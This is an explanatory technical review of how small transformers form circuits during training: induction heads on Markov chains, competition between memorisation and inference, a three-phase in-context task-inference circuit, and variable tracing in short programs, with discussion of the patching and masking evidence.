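If every entry of W is 0.2, every position scores 0.2 however far back the first layer looks, because the weights a_d add up to 1. Changing the first layer has no effect on the prediction, so training doesn't adjust it. Now suppose W gives 0.3 when the two states match and 0.2 otherwise. In the example sequence, the current state is 1 and position 4 holds a 2 that came after a 1. Looking one step back from position 4 now gives 0.3, while looking two steps back gives 0.2. How far back the first layer looks now affects the prediction, so training can improve that distance.

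Edelman and colleagues proved that when all weights start at zero, the first training step changes only W, raising all its entries and giving the matching ones an extra increase. After this step, the first layer still averages over all distances, so every position has nearly the same score and the output is close to a plain count of tokens. The partly formed induction circuit in this reduced model therefore behaves like the unigram rule. In the second step, the first layer begins to give more weight to the previous position.

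The proof covers two training steps in a model much simpler than a transformer, and the maps of the full transformer give less clear evidence that its second layer forms first. But the analysis also predicted that the first layer would, for a while, favour looking back an odd number of steps, although only looking back one step is useful. Edelman and colleagues found this pattern in real transformers shortly before the second drop in the loss, which is good evidence that the simpler model captures part of the process.

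### Does the unigram rule delay the bigram rule?

The model learns the unigram rule first, but that doesn't establish whether the rule helps or hinders what comes next. Edelman and colleagues tested this by changing how useful the rule was in training. They used two special kinds of chain:

| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every state equally common | 10, 60, 30% | 30, 10, 60% | 60, 30, 10% | Bigram; unigram is no better than guessing |
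| Next state independent of the current one | 50, 30, 20% | 50, 30, 20% | 50, 30, 20% | Unigram |

In the first kind, called *doubly stochastic*, every row and every column of the matrix adds up to 100%. Each state then makes up a third of the sequence in the long run, so token frequencies carry no information.

One group of models trained only on doubly stochastic chains. The other trained on a mixture of 75% doubly stochastic chains and 25% chains of the second kind. Both groups saw the same number of doubly stochastic sequences, so when each had seen 75,000, the mixture group had also seen about 25,000 of the second kind. Edelman and colleagues then tested both groups on the original, unrestricted chains.

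The group without useful token frequencies learned much faster and had no unigram plateau, although it had seen fewer sequences in total and had never trained on most of the kinds of chain in the test. In a version with four states, the researchers trained ten pairs of models. Both models in a pair got the same doubly stochastic sequences, but one also got extra sequences, which again delayed the induction head. An earlier experiment with two states varied how useful token frequencies were in small steps, and the plateau was short when those frequencies carried little information. The researchers present these results as loss curves and don't state how many times longer the plateau lasts.

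The experiments show that models learn the bigram rule more slowly when the training data favour the unigram rule, but they give weaker evidence that the learned heuristic itself causes the delay. In a chain where the next state doesn't depend on the current one, the unigram rule can use all 100 tokens, while the bigram rule uses only the third or so that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. The extra sequences therefore continue to favour spreading attention evenly after an induction head has started to form, which could slow its development whether or not the model had already learned a heuristic. Separating the two explanations would require weakening the heuristic inside the model without changing the data.

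Two other results suggest that the unigram rule is not only an obstacle. The models trained on the mixture finished with a somewhat lower loss, so the extra sequences eventually helped. And when the reduced model is trained on such a mixture, almost all of the learning signal in the first step comes from the sequences that favour the unigram rule. That step gives W its preference for matching states, which the first layer needs before it can learn. Edelman and colleagues claim only that the simpler solution "may delay" the better one.

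### When the next state depends on two earlier ones

The same kind of progression occurs when the next state depends on the previous two, so that the best rule counts triples, or *trigrams*. Edelman and colleagues trained models with three heads in each layer on sequences of 200 tokens. The models' output was first uniform, then unigram, then bigram and finally trigram, with long plateaus between the drops in the loss. A later section covers proofs about why such plateaus arise.

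One first-layer head attended to the previous token and another to the token before that, so the second layer could match both. In the original experiments, models with a single head per layer stopped improving at the bigram rule. Rajaraman and colleagues later showed that one head per layer can be enough to do better if training lasts long enough. A model that seems to have settled permanently on a heuristic may therefore only be on a very long plateau.

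### A limited set of chains

If the training sequences come from a fixed set of chains, the model can instead memorise the transition matrices and use the context to infer which one produced the sequence. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, studied this with sets of 4 to 2,048 chains, each with ten states. They used two-layer transformers with MLPs and sequences of 512 tokens.

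A model can predict the next state in four ways. It can use token frequencies or pair frequencies, and it can either estimate the next state from the context alone (*inference*) or look for the stored chains that best match the context (*retrieval*). Retrieval weights each stored chain by how probable it makes the context, then averages the chains' predictions of what follows the current state.

Suppose a model has stored two chains and is given the earlier sequence 1 2 1 2 1 3 1 2 1. In chain A, state 1 leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 10%, 60% and 30%, and both other states lead to them with probabilities 80%, 10% and 10%. In chain B, every state leads to them with probabilities 50%, 30% and 20%. Retrieval by tokens uses only the long-run frequencies of the states, which are 47%, 34% and 19% for A and 50%, 30% and 20% for B. Both fit the sequence about equally well, so each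 gets about half the weight. Retrieval by pairs multiplies the probabilities of the eight observed transitions, which gives about 0.027 for A and 0.0003 for B, so A gets 99% of the weight.

| Method | Next state 1 | Next state 2 | Next state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference from tokens | 56% | 33% | 11% |
| Inference from pairs | 14% | 57% | 29% |
| Retrieval by tokens | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| Retrieval by pairs | 11% | 60% | 30% |

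Retrieval by pairs needs less context than inference to predict well on a familiar chain, but it predicts badly on a new one because none of the stored matrices matches it.

Park and colleagues used two tests to tell the methods apart. The first shuffles the tokens in the context, which keeps their frequencies but destroys the pairs, so it has a large effect only on a model that uses pairs. The second gives the model a sequence from a new chain and compares its predictions with two sets of matrices, the training set and a random set of the same size. If the predictions are consistently closer to the training set, the model is using retrieval.

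Models trained on few chains settled on retrieval, while those trained on many learned to infer from pairs and did almost equally well on familiar and new chains. With 128 chains, an intermediate number, the loss on both familiar and new chains fell at around step 600, when the induction head formed. The loss on new chains then rose again while the loss on familiar chains kept falling, because retrieval by pairs, which did better only on the training chains, was gradually replacing inference from pairs.

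### Changes hidden by a smooth loss

To follow the competition, Park and colleagues fitted a weighted average of the four methods to the model's output at each checkpoint, and the fits were almost perfect. In one run with 128 chains and a different way of encoding positions, the weights shifted clearly between methods while the training loss fell smoothly. When inference from pairs appeared in that run, performance changed only slightly on familiar chains but sharply on new ones. Weights fitted only to familiar chains also predicted the model's performance on new ones at each stage, which would be unlikely if the weights merely summarized the training data.

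A good fit to the outputs doesn't prove that four separate circuits exist, because one gradually changing mechanism could also produce those outputs. Park and colleagues also have some evidence from inside the model. They could reconstruct the training matrices from its MLP neurons during the retrieval phases, including after the model had returned to retrieval, but not while it was inferring from pairs.

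Their other experiments show that the order of learning depends on what the architecture makes easy. When each token also recorded the latest transition, the model could count pairs without a previous-token head, and the phase of retrieval by tokens disappeared. When the residual stream was four times wider, the model needed sixteen times as many chains, 1,024, before inference from pairs appeared at all. Park and colleagues think the wider model memorises faster, so retrieval takes over before an induction head can form.

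### Tracing the competing circuits

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, identified the circuit behind each of the four methods. They treated the model as a network of connections between its attention layers, MLPs and output. They ablated one connection at a time by replacing its value with the average, and kept the connections that affected the prediction.

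| Method | First attention layer | Second attention layer | Role of the MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference from tokens | Averages over the sequence | Not needed | The first turns the average into a prediction |
| Retrieval by tokens | Averages over the sequence | Not needed | Both combine the average with the current state to retrieve a matrix |
| Inference from pairs | Reads the preceding state | Finds matching states, as an induction head | The first passes on the pair information |
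| Retrieval by pairs | Reads the preceding state | Averages over the sequence | The first encodes each pair; the second retrieves the prediction |

Gibson and colleagues call the last circuit a *task recognition head*. It averages all the encoded pairs into a *task vector*, which identifies the chain. To test this, they patched the task vector from one chain's sequence into another's. The model then predicted according to the first chain's matrix.

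The first MLP has to encode each pair as a unit. If it added a vector for the first state to a vector for the second, averaging over the sequence would leave only the token frequencies. The sequences 1 1 1 2 2 2 1 and 1 2 1 2 1 2 1, for example, would give the same average, although their transitions are very different.

Inference from pairs and retrieval from pairs both use the first layer's attention to the preceding state. When a model changes from inference to retrieval, the second layer's attention goes from selective to diffuse, while the first layer still attends to the preceding state. This suggests that the model reuses the first layer's mechanism and replaces the second layer's.

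### Speed and capacity

Gibson and colleagues found that two thresholds determine which circuit dominates. Models trained on fewer than about 94 chains went straight to memorising them, while models trained on more formed an induction head first. Of 64 models trained on exactly 94 chains with different seeds, some formed an induction head early and the rest still had none after 50,000 steps.

The proposed explanation is a race. The time an induction head needs doesn't depend on the number of chains, while memorisation takes longer as the number grows. Suppose the output is a mixture of the two circuits:

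prediction = g × (prediction of circuit A) + (1 − g) × (prediction of circuit B)

The learning signal for circuit A is multiplied by g, and the signal for circuit B by 1 − g. If A is slightly better early on, g rises. At g = 0.9, B gets a ninth as much signal as A for an equally useful change, so it may never catch up, even if it would have been better in the end.

Two interventions support this explanation. Slowing the learning of attention to the preceding state, without changing the architecture, roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the second MLP the identity of the chain, which speeds up memorisation, raised it about tenfold. These interventions act on the mechanisms more directly than changing the training data does. The race explains how one mechanism can hold back another, but the experiments tested competition between memorisation and the induction head, so they don't settle whether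 the unigram rule delays the induction head.

Above 94 chains, the induction head may still be temporary. The model continues to memorise slowly and eventually switches to retrieval if it has enough capacity. Gibson and colleagues estimate that models stop making this switch at around 7,000 chains. They extrapolated that figure from the time models took to switch, which grew roughly with the inverse square of the distance to the threshold. A separate extrapolation, from the share of chains that models had memorised, gave about 5,000. Experiments with a reduced model suggest that the limit depends mainly on how well the second MLP can turn a task vector into the right probabilities. Removing one of its hidden layers lowered the threshold by a factor of ten.

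### What starts the induction circuit

Gibson and colleagues also studied the move from token counts to pair counts when the supply of chains is unlimited, as in Edelman and colleagues' task. They simplified the transformer until two numbers dominated its training: δ, the strength of the first layer's attention to the preceding state, and β, the strength of the second layer's matching. Near the plateau, most of the benefit comes from having both, so a model with neither gets little training signal to develop either one.

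Two small statistical effects start the growth of δ and β. A random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, which increases δ. A similar weak correlation increases β faster. Both numbers grow slowly until they are large enough for the softmax to make attention selective, and then the loss drops abruptly. When the researchers removed the first effect by redrawing the second-to-last state of each sequence, δ grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it, as their theory predicted. The theory also predicts a longer plateau for longer sequences. Going from 256 to 1,024 tokens should make it about 3.2 times as long if the model learns only from the last prediction in each sequence. These results hold for a basic training method, and more sophisticated optimisers can give different results.

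In Edelman and colleagues' reduced model, the first layer gets no training signal until the second has started to form. Gibson and colleagues' model differs in having a direct route from the first layer to the output, one of three routes that produce token counts during the plateau. The finished induction circuit doesn't use this route, but early in training the route provides most of the signal for attending to the preceding state. Part of the mechanism behind the unigram rule can therefore help start the circuit that replaces it, even if that circuit forms more slowly on training data that favour the rule.

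Circuits other than induction heads can also count pairs. Gibson and colleagues found that a task recognition head can learn the bigram rule for new chains if its task vector is large enough to hold the whole transition matrix (about 100 numbers for ten states) and the training chains are varied enough. When they forced the second attention layer to average evenly, which rules out an induction head, a transformer with a residual stream of about that size still went through all four phases. Two models can therefore make the same pair-based predictions with different circuits.

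## Inferring a task from examples: three circuits in succession

In the Markov-chain experiments, a model could do well by counting states in the sequence it was reading. Minegishi and colleagues designed a task in which the model has to store several possible answers in its weights and use the context to choose between them, because it can't copy the answer from the context. The model's accuracy rose in three steps, with a different attention pattern at each step.

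### A task that copying cannot solve

Each input has four items with their labels, followed by a final item that the model has to label. There are 64 classes of item and 32 labels. Each of three tasks is a fixed, random assignment of labels to classes, and all the labels in one input follow the same task. The task isn't named in the input, so the model has to infer it from the examples. Similarly, in "France → Paris, Spain → Madrid, Japan → ?", the examples show that the answer should be a capital city.

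In the standard setting, the researchers don't place the final item's class among the examples, so an induction head has nothing to match. The following miniature version has two tasks, six classes and six labels:

| | ant | bee | cat | dog | elk | fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Task 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

For the input "ant 3, bee 5, cat 1, dog 6, fox", the right answer is 4, because the examples follow task 1. No example or rule in the input connects fox to 4, so the model must have stored both of fox's labels during training.

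The model has two attention layers with one head each and no MLP between them. A small MLP after the second layer turns the vector at the final position into a label. Training uses only the prediction for the final item.

### Three plateaus and three attention patterns

Accuracy levelled off first at 30–40%, then at about 75%, and finally reached 100%. Minegishi and colleagues set the boundaries with their rule for sudden rises in accuracy and named a circuit for each phase:

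| Circuit | Accuracy | First layer | Second layer | Information that reaches the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-context | 30–40% | Final position reads itself | Final position reads itself | The final item |
| Semi-context | About 75% | Final position reads the labels | Final position reads itself | The final item and the set of labels |
| Full-context | 100% | Each label position reads the item before it | Final position reads the label positions | The final item and the labelled examples |

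In the first phase, the miniature model could narrow the label for fox only to 4 or 1 and would have to guess between them. With three tasks, a guess is right slightly more than a third of the time, because two tasks sometimes give a class the same label. If the labels are independent, the best possible accuracy is about 36%, which is consistent with the first plateau.

In the second phase, the model also has the labels 3, 5, 1 and 6. In the miniature version, each task uses every label once. If task 2 applied, the label 1 could belong only to fox, but fox isn't among the examples, so task 1 must apply and the answer is 4. The model can infer this without matching each example to its label.

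That method fails on the input "ant 3, bee 5, dog 6, elk 2, fox" because neither 4 nor 1 appears. The pair "ant 3" still identifies task 1, since task 2 would label ant as 5. The third circuit can use this information because it combines the items and labels.

The attention scores introduced earlier change at the same boundaries. When accuracy first rises, the bigram score, which measures how much the final position attends to itself, is high in both layers. When the second phase starts, the bigram score falls in the first layer and label attention rises there, while the second layer's bigram score stays high. When the third phase starts, the first layer's chunk-example score rises, meaning that labels attend more to their own items, and label attention rises in the second layer.

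### How much the labels reveal

Minegishi and colleagues calculated the middle circuit's accuracy for a simplified setting like the miniature one. The simplified setting has two tasks, K classes and K labels. No class appears twice in an input, and no class has the same label in both tasks.

Suppose task 1 applies. The final item's label under task 2 is the wrong answer, and under task 1 that label belongs to exactly one other class. The four examples come from the K − 1 classes other than the final item's, so they include that class with probability

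p = 4 / (K − 1)

If they include it, the model can rule out the wrong answer. If they don't, the two tasks remain equally likely and it has to guess. Its accuracy is therefore

p + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2 + 2/(K − 1)

| Classes | Chance that the labels settle the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57% | 79% |
| 16 | 27% | 63% |
| 32 | 13% | 56% |
| 256 | 2% | 51% |

The accuracy of the models restricted to the middle pattern, described earlier, matched the formula almost exactly for 8, 16 and 32 classes.

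The formula doesn't explain the 75% plateau in the main experiment. For 64 classes it gives only 53%, barely better than guessing between two tasks. The main experiment differs because its 64 classes share 32 labels, so a label can be common in one task and rare in another. If a label belongs to four classes in task 1, one in task 2 and none in task 3, seeing it makes task 1 about 80% likely. Four such clues are often enough to identify the task. By a rough calculation, the best accuracy possible from the final item and the labels is about 78%, assuming that each class gets its label independently in each task. This circuit could therefore plausibly produce the observed plateau, although the exclusion rule alone would not.

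### When a phase disappears

Models with 128 or 256 classes went directly from the first plateau to full accuracy. In the simplified setting, this happens because the labels almost never determine the answer when there are many classes, so the middle circuit does little better than the first. The same holds when classes share labels. With 256 classes and 32 labels, each label belongs to about eight classes in every task, and the differences between tasks are small compared with eight.

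Even without a plateau, the middle circuit may have formed briefly and improved accuracy too little to notice. But training only weakly favors a circuit with such a small benefit, so it may never have formed.

Other changes to the data or the input also removed phases:

| Change | Effect on the phases |
|---|---|
| One task | Accuracy rises in a single phase |
| More tasks, up to 18 | Sudden jumps remain, but the first plateau is lower and the next jump comes later |
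| 32 classes | The first phase tends to disappear |
| More variation within each class | The middle phase disappears; with the most variation, the first does too |
| Some classes much more common than others | The first or middle phase tends to disappear |
| 16 or more examples per input | Accuracy rises in a single phase |

When one task was much more common than the others, the model memorised that task first. On the remaining tasks, it skipped the first phase and went directly to the full-context circuit. The average accuracy hid most of this difference.

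Minegishi and colleagues conclude that the two early circuits fail to appear when items are hard to memorise because the model then relies more on context. That explanation works for tasks in which the model can copy the answer, but it is incomplete here because the examples don't contain the final item's class, so the full-context circuit also needs the stored labels. Timing may be part of the reason, since slow memorisation gives the attention heads longer to develop the final pattern before the stored labels are useful. The model may therefore never spend long on an intermediate solution. Measuring when each attention pattern forms in these runs would test this.

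### Shuffled labels

The middle circuit uses the labels without their items, so it should still work when the labels are paired with the wrong items. Minegishi and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the four labels among the four items. As expected, accuracy on these inputs rose when the middle circuit appeared.

They suggest that a similar circuit explains a result from Min and colleagues (2022), who found that language models lose little accuracy when the examples in a prompt have random labels. The connection is tentative because assigning random labels, unlike shuffling, can change the set of labels in the prompt. A language model may also label a glowing review "positive" because of its pretraining, regardless of the labels in the examples.

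Shuffling could also help establish what the third circuit does. Its attention pattern suggests that it uses item-label pairs, but a model could reach full accuracy without them. In the miniature version, the items ant, bee, dog and elk have the labels 3, 5, 6 and 2 under task 1, but 5, 4, 2 and 3 under task 2. The two sets of labels differ, so the model could identify the task from the set alone, without knowing which label goes with which item.

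The architecture makes this alternative worth testing. In Gibson and colleagues' Markov-chain model, the first MLP keeps pairs distinct when attention averages over them. Minegishi and colleagues' model has no MLP between its layers, so it can preserve the pairings only if its attention weights vary with the items and labels. Shuffling the labels should reduce accuracy if the circuit depends on pairs, but not if it compares sets. Minegishi and colleagues discuss the rise during the second phase but not how the final circuit handles shuffled labels.

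### Circuit changes behind a smooth accuracy curve

With two heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly, without the three plateaus. When the bigram score of one second-layer head jumped, the corresponding first-layer head was reading the labels, so the two resembled the middle circuit. This pair later developed the full-context pattern. The other pair read the final item throughout training.

In a model with four heads per layer, two heads kept the first pattern and two developed the last. Minegishi and colleagues think that several heads can learn different circuits in parallel, so accuracy improves more smoothly. Accuracy also improved more smoothly in models with one head per layer but four or five layers, and their first two layers still ended up with the full-context pattern.

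The single-head model has to change its old attention pattern to form a new one, while the two-head model can keep both. If the old pattern remains, the new circuit may override or reuse it, or the old pattern may have no effect on the output. The residual stream already carries the final item forward, so the model may not need a head to read it again. Ablating that head at several checkpoints would show whether it still contributes.

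Output statistics can also show abrupt changes in language models that the loss curve doesn't. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), the loss fell smoothly in all five runs, but the average length of correct words jumped from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. Several other measures of the output changed in the same part of training, though none of these measures identifies the circuits involved.

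### Attention maps and masking

The evidence for which circuit operates in each phase comes mainly from attention maps. They match the accuracy boundaries well, but their scores should be compared with what evenly spread attention would give. Attention spread evenly over all nine positions would give a label-attention score of 4/9, or 0.44, because four of the positions are labels. Attention spread evenly over the positions each label can read would give an average chunk-example score of about 0.26, because the first label can read only two positions and each later label can read more.

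*In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025), an earlier workshop version, plots label attention that stays below 0.5 and a chunk-example score that stays below 0.4 for the single-head model. Both scores rise clearly at the boundaries, but the final attention pattern is much less selective than the circuit diagrams suggest. Because the scores are averages, they also can't show whether attention varies with particular item-label pairs.

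Masking provides stronger evidence. Before training, the researchers removed every attention connection except those belonging to one phase's circuit. Models restricted to the first, second or third circuit levelled off at the accuracy of the corresponding phase. This shows that each circuit is enough to reach its own plateau and that the first two can't support the final accuracy.

It doesn't prove that the unrestricted model uses each pattern in the same way. A direct test would be to block the final position from reading the labels in an unrestricted model from the middle phase. If the middle circuit produces the 75% accuracy, blocking should reduce it to about 36%. Patching the labels from another input would test this further.

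Masking also showed that the two earlier circuits are not necessary steps, since a model restricted to the full-context pattern reached 100% in a single rise. But the mask gave the model an attention pattern that it would normally have to discover, so the experiment can't establish whether the early circuits speed up or delay that discovery.

The task implies some reuse, because the first circuit needs the associations between each class and its possible labels, and the last circuit needs the same associations to choose the right label. The final model could use the same weights for both purposes or store the associations again elsewhere. Determining which it does would require following the MLP as well as the attention heads.

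### From the toy model to language models

Minegishi and colleagues looked for similar attention patterns in GPT2-XL, a pretrained language model with 48 layers. They used 872 film reviews, each preceded in its prompt by two labelled reviews. In the early layers, the label positions attended more to the text of their own reviews. In the middle and later layers, the final position attended more to the labels. The full-context circuit follows the same order.

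The GPT2-XL result supports a much narrower claim than the statement in Minegishi's conference slides that "the toy findings really scale". The researchers examined one finished model, so they could observe an order across layers but not whether one circuit succeeded another, which would require checkpoints from training. They also did not alter the attention to see whether the predictions depended on it, and averaging over all the heads in each layer could hide heads with very different roles. In the review task, unlike the toy task, the answer often appears as a label in the prompt, so the model can copy it.

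*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) provides the missing causal evidence for fully trained models. Gao and Gao studied three language models with 3–4 billion parameters on prompts that label sentences with invented words, such as "foo" for a pleasant experience and "bar" for an unpleasant one. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the position of its label. About ninety heads in later layers compare these classes with the class of the final sentence and copy the matching label.

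To test the first step, the researchers replaced one example sentence with a sentence of the opposite class but kept its label. This reduced the log-odds of the right answer by 2.87, dividing the odds by about 18. Patching only the keys at the label positions in the later layers accounted for 2.35 of the 2.87. Replacing the sentence with another from the same class had almost no effect. These models therefore do use the pairing of sentences and labels, at least when the labels have no meaning of their own.

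This circuit resembles an induction head that matches by class instead of by exact token. It copies a label from the prompt, whereas the toy model uses the prompt to select an answer from its weights. In this respect the toy model is closer to function-vector heads, which carry task information to the answer position. So Gao and Gao confirm that label positions can store information about their examples, but not that language models pass through the toy model's three phases.

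On other synthetic tasks, too, models learn skills in a regular order. Models in *In-Context Algebra* (2025) first learned to predict symbols such as "=" and ",", then learned which elements could be an answer. Later they learned to copy facts from the context, at first word for word and then with the two terms reversed. The order was the same across random seeds.

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, also found three stages, this time in a one-layer model trained on relations between entities in two groups with the same structure. The model first memorised facts, then combined pairs of facts, and finally matched entities across the groups. It learned to match them after the vectors for corresponding entities had become aligned, so that adding roughly the same vector to the vector of any entity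 in the first group gave that of its counterpart in the second. The follow-up doesn't retest the three attention circuits, but it shows that a late jump in ability can depend on how a model arranges its token vectors as well as on where its heads attend.

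## Tracing variables in small programs: the heuristic stays in use

A model with many heads per layer can hold both an old rule and a new one. Wu and colleagues found that their transformer still answered many programs with the number on the first line, even after it had learned to trace variables properly.

### A short program by hand

Each program has 16 assignments and a final line that names a variable. The model has to give that variable's value, which is always a digit. A shortened example from the paper's appendix has six assignments:

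| Line | Text | Value of the new variable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `a = 1` | 1 |
| 2 | `b = a` | 1 |
| 3 | `d = 2` | 2 |
| 4 | `e = d` | 2 |
| 5 | `c = b` | 1 |
| 6 | `f = e` | 2 |
| 7 | `#c:` | |

To find the value of `c`, the model has to trace `c` to `b` on line 5, `b` to `a` on line 2, and `a` to 1 on line 1. This chain has three assignments, or *hops*. The other chain, from `f` through `e` and `d` to 2, is a distractor.

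The full programs have chains of one to four hops and several distractors, some of which branch off the relevant chain. The model has 37.8 million parameters and 12 layers, each with eight heads. It was trained on 450,000 programs and tested on 49,000 others. In a separate run, the researchers left 10% of the variable-number combinations out of the training data. Test accuracy rose in much the same way, so the model does not depend on having seen each letter with each digit.

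### Why the first line is a good guess

Line 1 always contains a number because there is no earlier variable to refer to. On each later line, the program generator writes a number 30% of the time and refers to an earlier variable 70% of the time. When it refers back, the probability that it extends a given chain is proportional to the cube of that chain's length.

Suppose one chain has three assignments and another has one. Their weights are 27 and 1, so the generator extends the longer chain about 96% of the time. A chain that starts on line 1 can grow before others begin, and cubing the lengths increases its advantage. The generator uses the same weights to choose the variable on the last line, so the answer is more likely to come from a long chain, and therefore to be a number that appears early in the program.

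Wu and colleagues then selected programs so that chains of one, two, three and four hops were equally common. The early lines are a poor guess for one-hop programs, whose answer can be on any line that contains a number.

The cubic weighting was meant to prevent a different shortcut. When programs were generated in simpler ways, models could pick the answer from the longest chain without tracing anything. The weighting produces several long chains per program, so that shortcut fails, but it also makes the first line informative.

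### Three phases of training

| Phase | Training steps | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a digit | 0–800 | About 12% |
| Early-line heuristics | 1,200–14,000 | 56% |
| General mechanism | 34,000–105,400 | 99%, then above 99.9% |

In the first phase, the model learns only that the answer is a digit. Guessing among ten digits would give about 10% accuracy. Accuracy then jumps to 56% as the model learns two heuristics. The *line-1 heuristic* gives the number on the first line, and the *line-2 heuristic* gives the number on the second line if there is one. The last rise in accuracy begins around step 14,000, and the paper dates the third phase from step 34,000.

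During the second phase, the model got over 90% of programs right when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% when it was on line 2. When line 2 contains a number, so does line 1, and a rule based only on position has to give one of them priority. This conflict probably explains part of the difference.

### Following one number through the network

The patching experiment changes the number at the root of the relevant chain. If the example program ends with `#f:`, the root is the 2 on line 3, and the changed version might have a 7 there. If patching the vector at one position and layer makes the model answer 7, that vector carried the number. Once the number has moved elsewhere, patching its old position no longer changes the answer.

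In the finished model, the patches revealed two routes. When the answer is on line 1 and the chain has two to four hops, the number moves by the end of layer 1 directly to the final colon, where the model gives its answer. In other programs, the number mostly moves along the chain, from the right-hand side of one assignment to that of the next, then to the variable on the last line, and finally to the colon. In one-hop programs with the answer on line 1, the number seems to take both routes.

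Wu and colleagues looked for the heads that move the number along the chain by patching one head at a time on programs whose answers come after line 2. In their notation, 6.5 is head 5 in layer 6. The last column of this table applies their findings to the example with `#f:`.

| Step | Heads | Movement in the example |
|---|---|---|
| First hop | 6.5 and, less strongly, 7.7 | From the 2 on line 3 to the `d` on line 4 |
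| Second and third hops | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 | To the `e` on line 6, then to the `f` on the last line |
| Output | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 | To the final colon |

Head 8.3 takes part in both the second and third hops, which suggests that the model represents values similarly at each stage of the chain.

For four-hop programs, patching fails to locate the number after the second assignment, although the model answers these programs correctly. The number may travel by several routes at once, so changing any single vector has too little effect. The head-by-head account is therefore well supported for short chains but incomplete for the longest ones.

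The model also did well on chains of up to 13 hops when the answer was not on one of the first lines. It has fewer than 13 layers, so it can't be following the chain one hop per layer. It may instead use *pointer doubling*, in which the model links each variable to the one two steps back, then four, then eight, so that four rounds cover up to 16 hops. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) notes that transformers which apply the same layers repeatedly can carry out this algorithm. But the 13-hop test may also be easier than it looks, because if those programs have 16 assignments, only three lines lie outside the relevant chain, and a model could often find the right number by picking the longest chain.

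### Names and numbers in separate subspaces

To find the right line, a head needs information about which variable that line defines. In `d = 2`, a model that processes tokens from left to right can store the name `d` at the position of the 2, but it can't store the 2 at the position of `d`, which comes earlier. A later head could then search for the name and copy the number, much as an induction head searches for a matching token and copies the one after it.

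Wu and colleagues found that the residual stream at the right-hand side of assignments encodes both numbers and variable names. They compressed it from 512 dimensions to 256 components, then trained one classifier to identify the number and another to identify the variable's name. The number classifier used only 10 components and the name classifier only 26, which matches the ten digits and 26 letters.

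The researchers then swapped only these components between two programs at the input to layer 6. Swapping the number components changed the answer as intended in 92.17% of cases, and swapping the name components did so in 87.08%. These swaps are much stronger evidence than the classifiers, because a classifier can detect information that the model never uses.

The model doesn't seem to keep a full table of variables and values. Classifiers applied at the end of each line recovered at most 30.87% of the assigned values and 8.90% of complete program states. But each classifier used only one position and layer at a time and could detect only linearly encoded information. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) also warns that a vector that doesn't contain a value can still serve as an address that a later position uses to find it. Failing to decode a value from a vector therefore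 doesn't rule out that the vector helps retrieve it.

### One heuristic kept, another dropped

Wu and colleagues' central claim is that the general mechanism sits on top of the line heuristics, "overriding them only when needed". To test this, they patched the final colon at layer 2 in checkpoints from throughout training. The chain-tracing heads have not yet acted at that layer, so a successful patch shows that the number reached the colon by the short route.

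For programs with the answer on line 1, patching this position changed the answer in more than 80% of cases throughout training. The line-1 heuristic therefore remained in use after the model had learned to trace variables. For programs with the answer on line 2, the same patch changed the answer only early in training. Patches along the chain began to change it later, so the general mechanism took over for these programs.

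The claim that the model builds on its heuristics holds for the line-1 heuristic but not for the line-2 heuristic. The paper doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that the line-1 heuristic got over 90% of its programs right, which left little error for training to correct. The line-2 heuristic failed on about a third of its programs, so a better mechanism could have reduced the error more. In modular addition, by contrast, training removed the memorised answers once a general circuit existed.

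The line-2 heuristic may still be operating, because a patch can have no effect even when the route it tests is active. The model may still copy the second line's number to the colon, where later layers outweigh it. To find out, a researcher could disable the chain-tracing heads and check whether the model goes back to answering with the line-2 number.

### Is the line-1 heuristic overridden?

An override requires that the number on line 1 still reaches the colon in programs where it is the wrong answer. The published patching curves don't test this directly, because the researchers always change the root of the relevant chain, so the number on line 1 stays the same when the answer is elsewhere.

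The order of the layers is a good reason to expect an override. The number on line 1 reaches the colon by the end of layer 1, but the heads that trace the chain are in layers 6 to 9, so the model copies the number before it has computed whether the chain leads to line 1. It may use a simple cue to avoid some bad copies, but it probably makes many and corrects them in later layers. Wu and colleagues' companion website has a tool that checks individual programs by comparing the logit of the correct answer with that of the first line's number at each layer.

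A more direct test would change only the number on line 1 in programs whose answer is on another line. If the logit of the new number rises at the colon in the early layers and the final answer stays correct, the heuristic is operating and later layers override it.

The finished model was trained only on programs with 16 assignments, and tests on other lengths show that it still depends on the heuristic. When the answer was on line 2 or later, the model remained accurate on programs from 2 to 25 lines long. But when the answer was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply on programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17.

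The general mechanism could presumably solve many of these programs, since it handles other answers at the same lengths, but it doesn't compensate when the heuristic fails. So the new circuit hasn't made the heuristic redundant. Removing the heuristic might leave the chain-tracing circuit intact and still make the model worse on programs with the answer on line 1.

The heuristic may depend on length because it finds line 1 partly by distance. Each assignment takes four tokens, including the line break, so in a 16-assignment program the number on line 1 is 64 tokens before the final colon. With 20 assignments, the token 64 positions back is on line 5. Distance can't be the only cue, because accuracy didn't collapse when the length changed by one line.

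The line-1 answers also became less accurate as chains grew longer than four hops. The paper's text describes high accuracy for all answers beyond line 1, but a figure caption reports a decline for line 2 as well. If the caption is right, part of the line-2 heuristic may have survived in a form that the patches didn't detect.

### How far the evidence goes

Wu and colleagues trained the model with six random seeds. All six accuracy curves had three phases with similar transition points, but the researchers traced the circuit in only one run. In that run, the model kept the line-1 heuristic and dropped the line-2 heuristic. The other five may differ, and checking would require repeating the colon patch in each.

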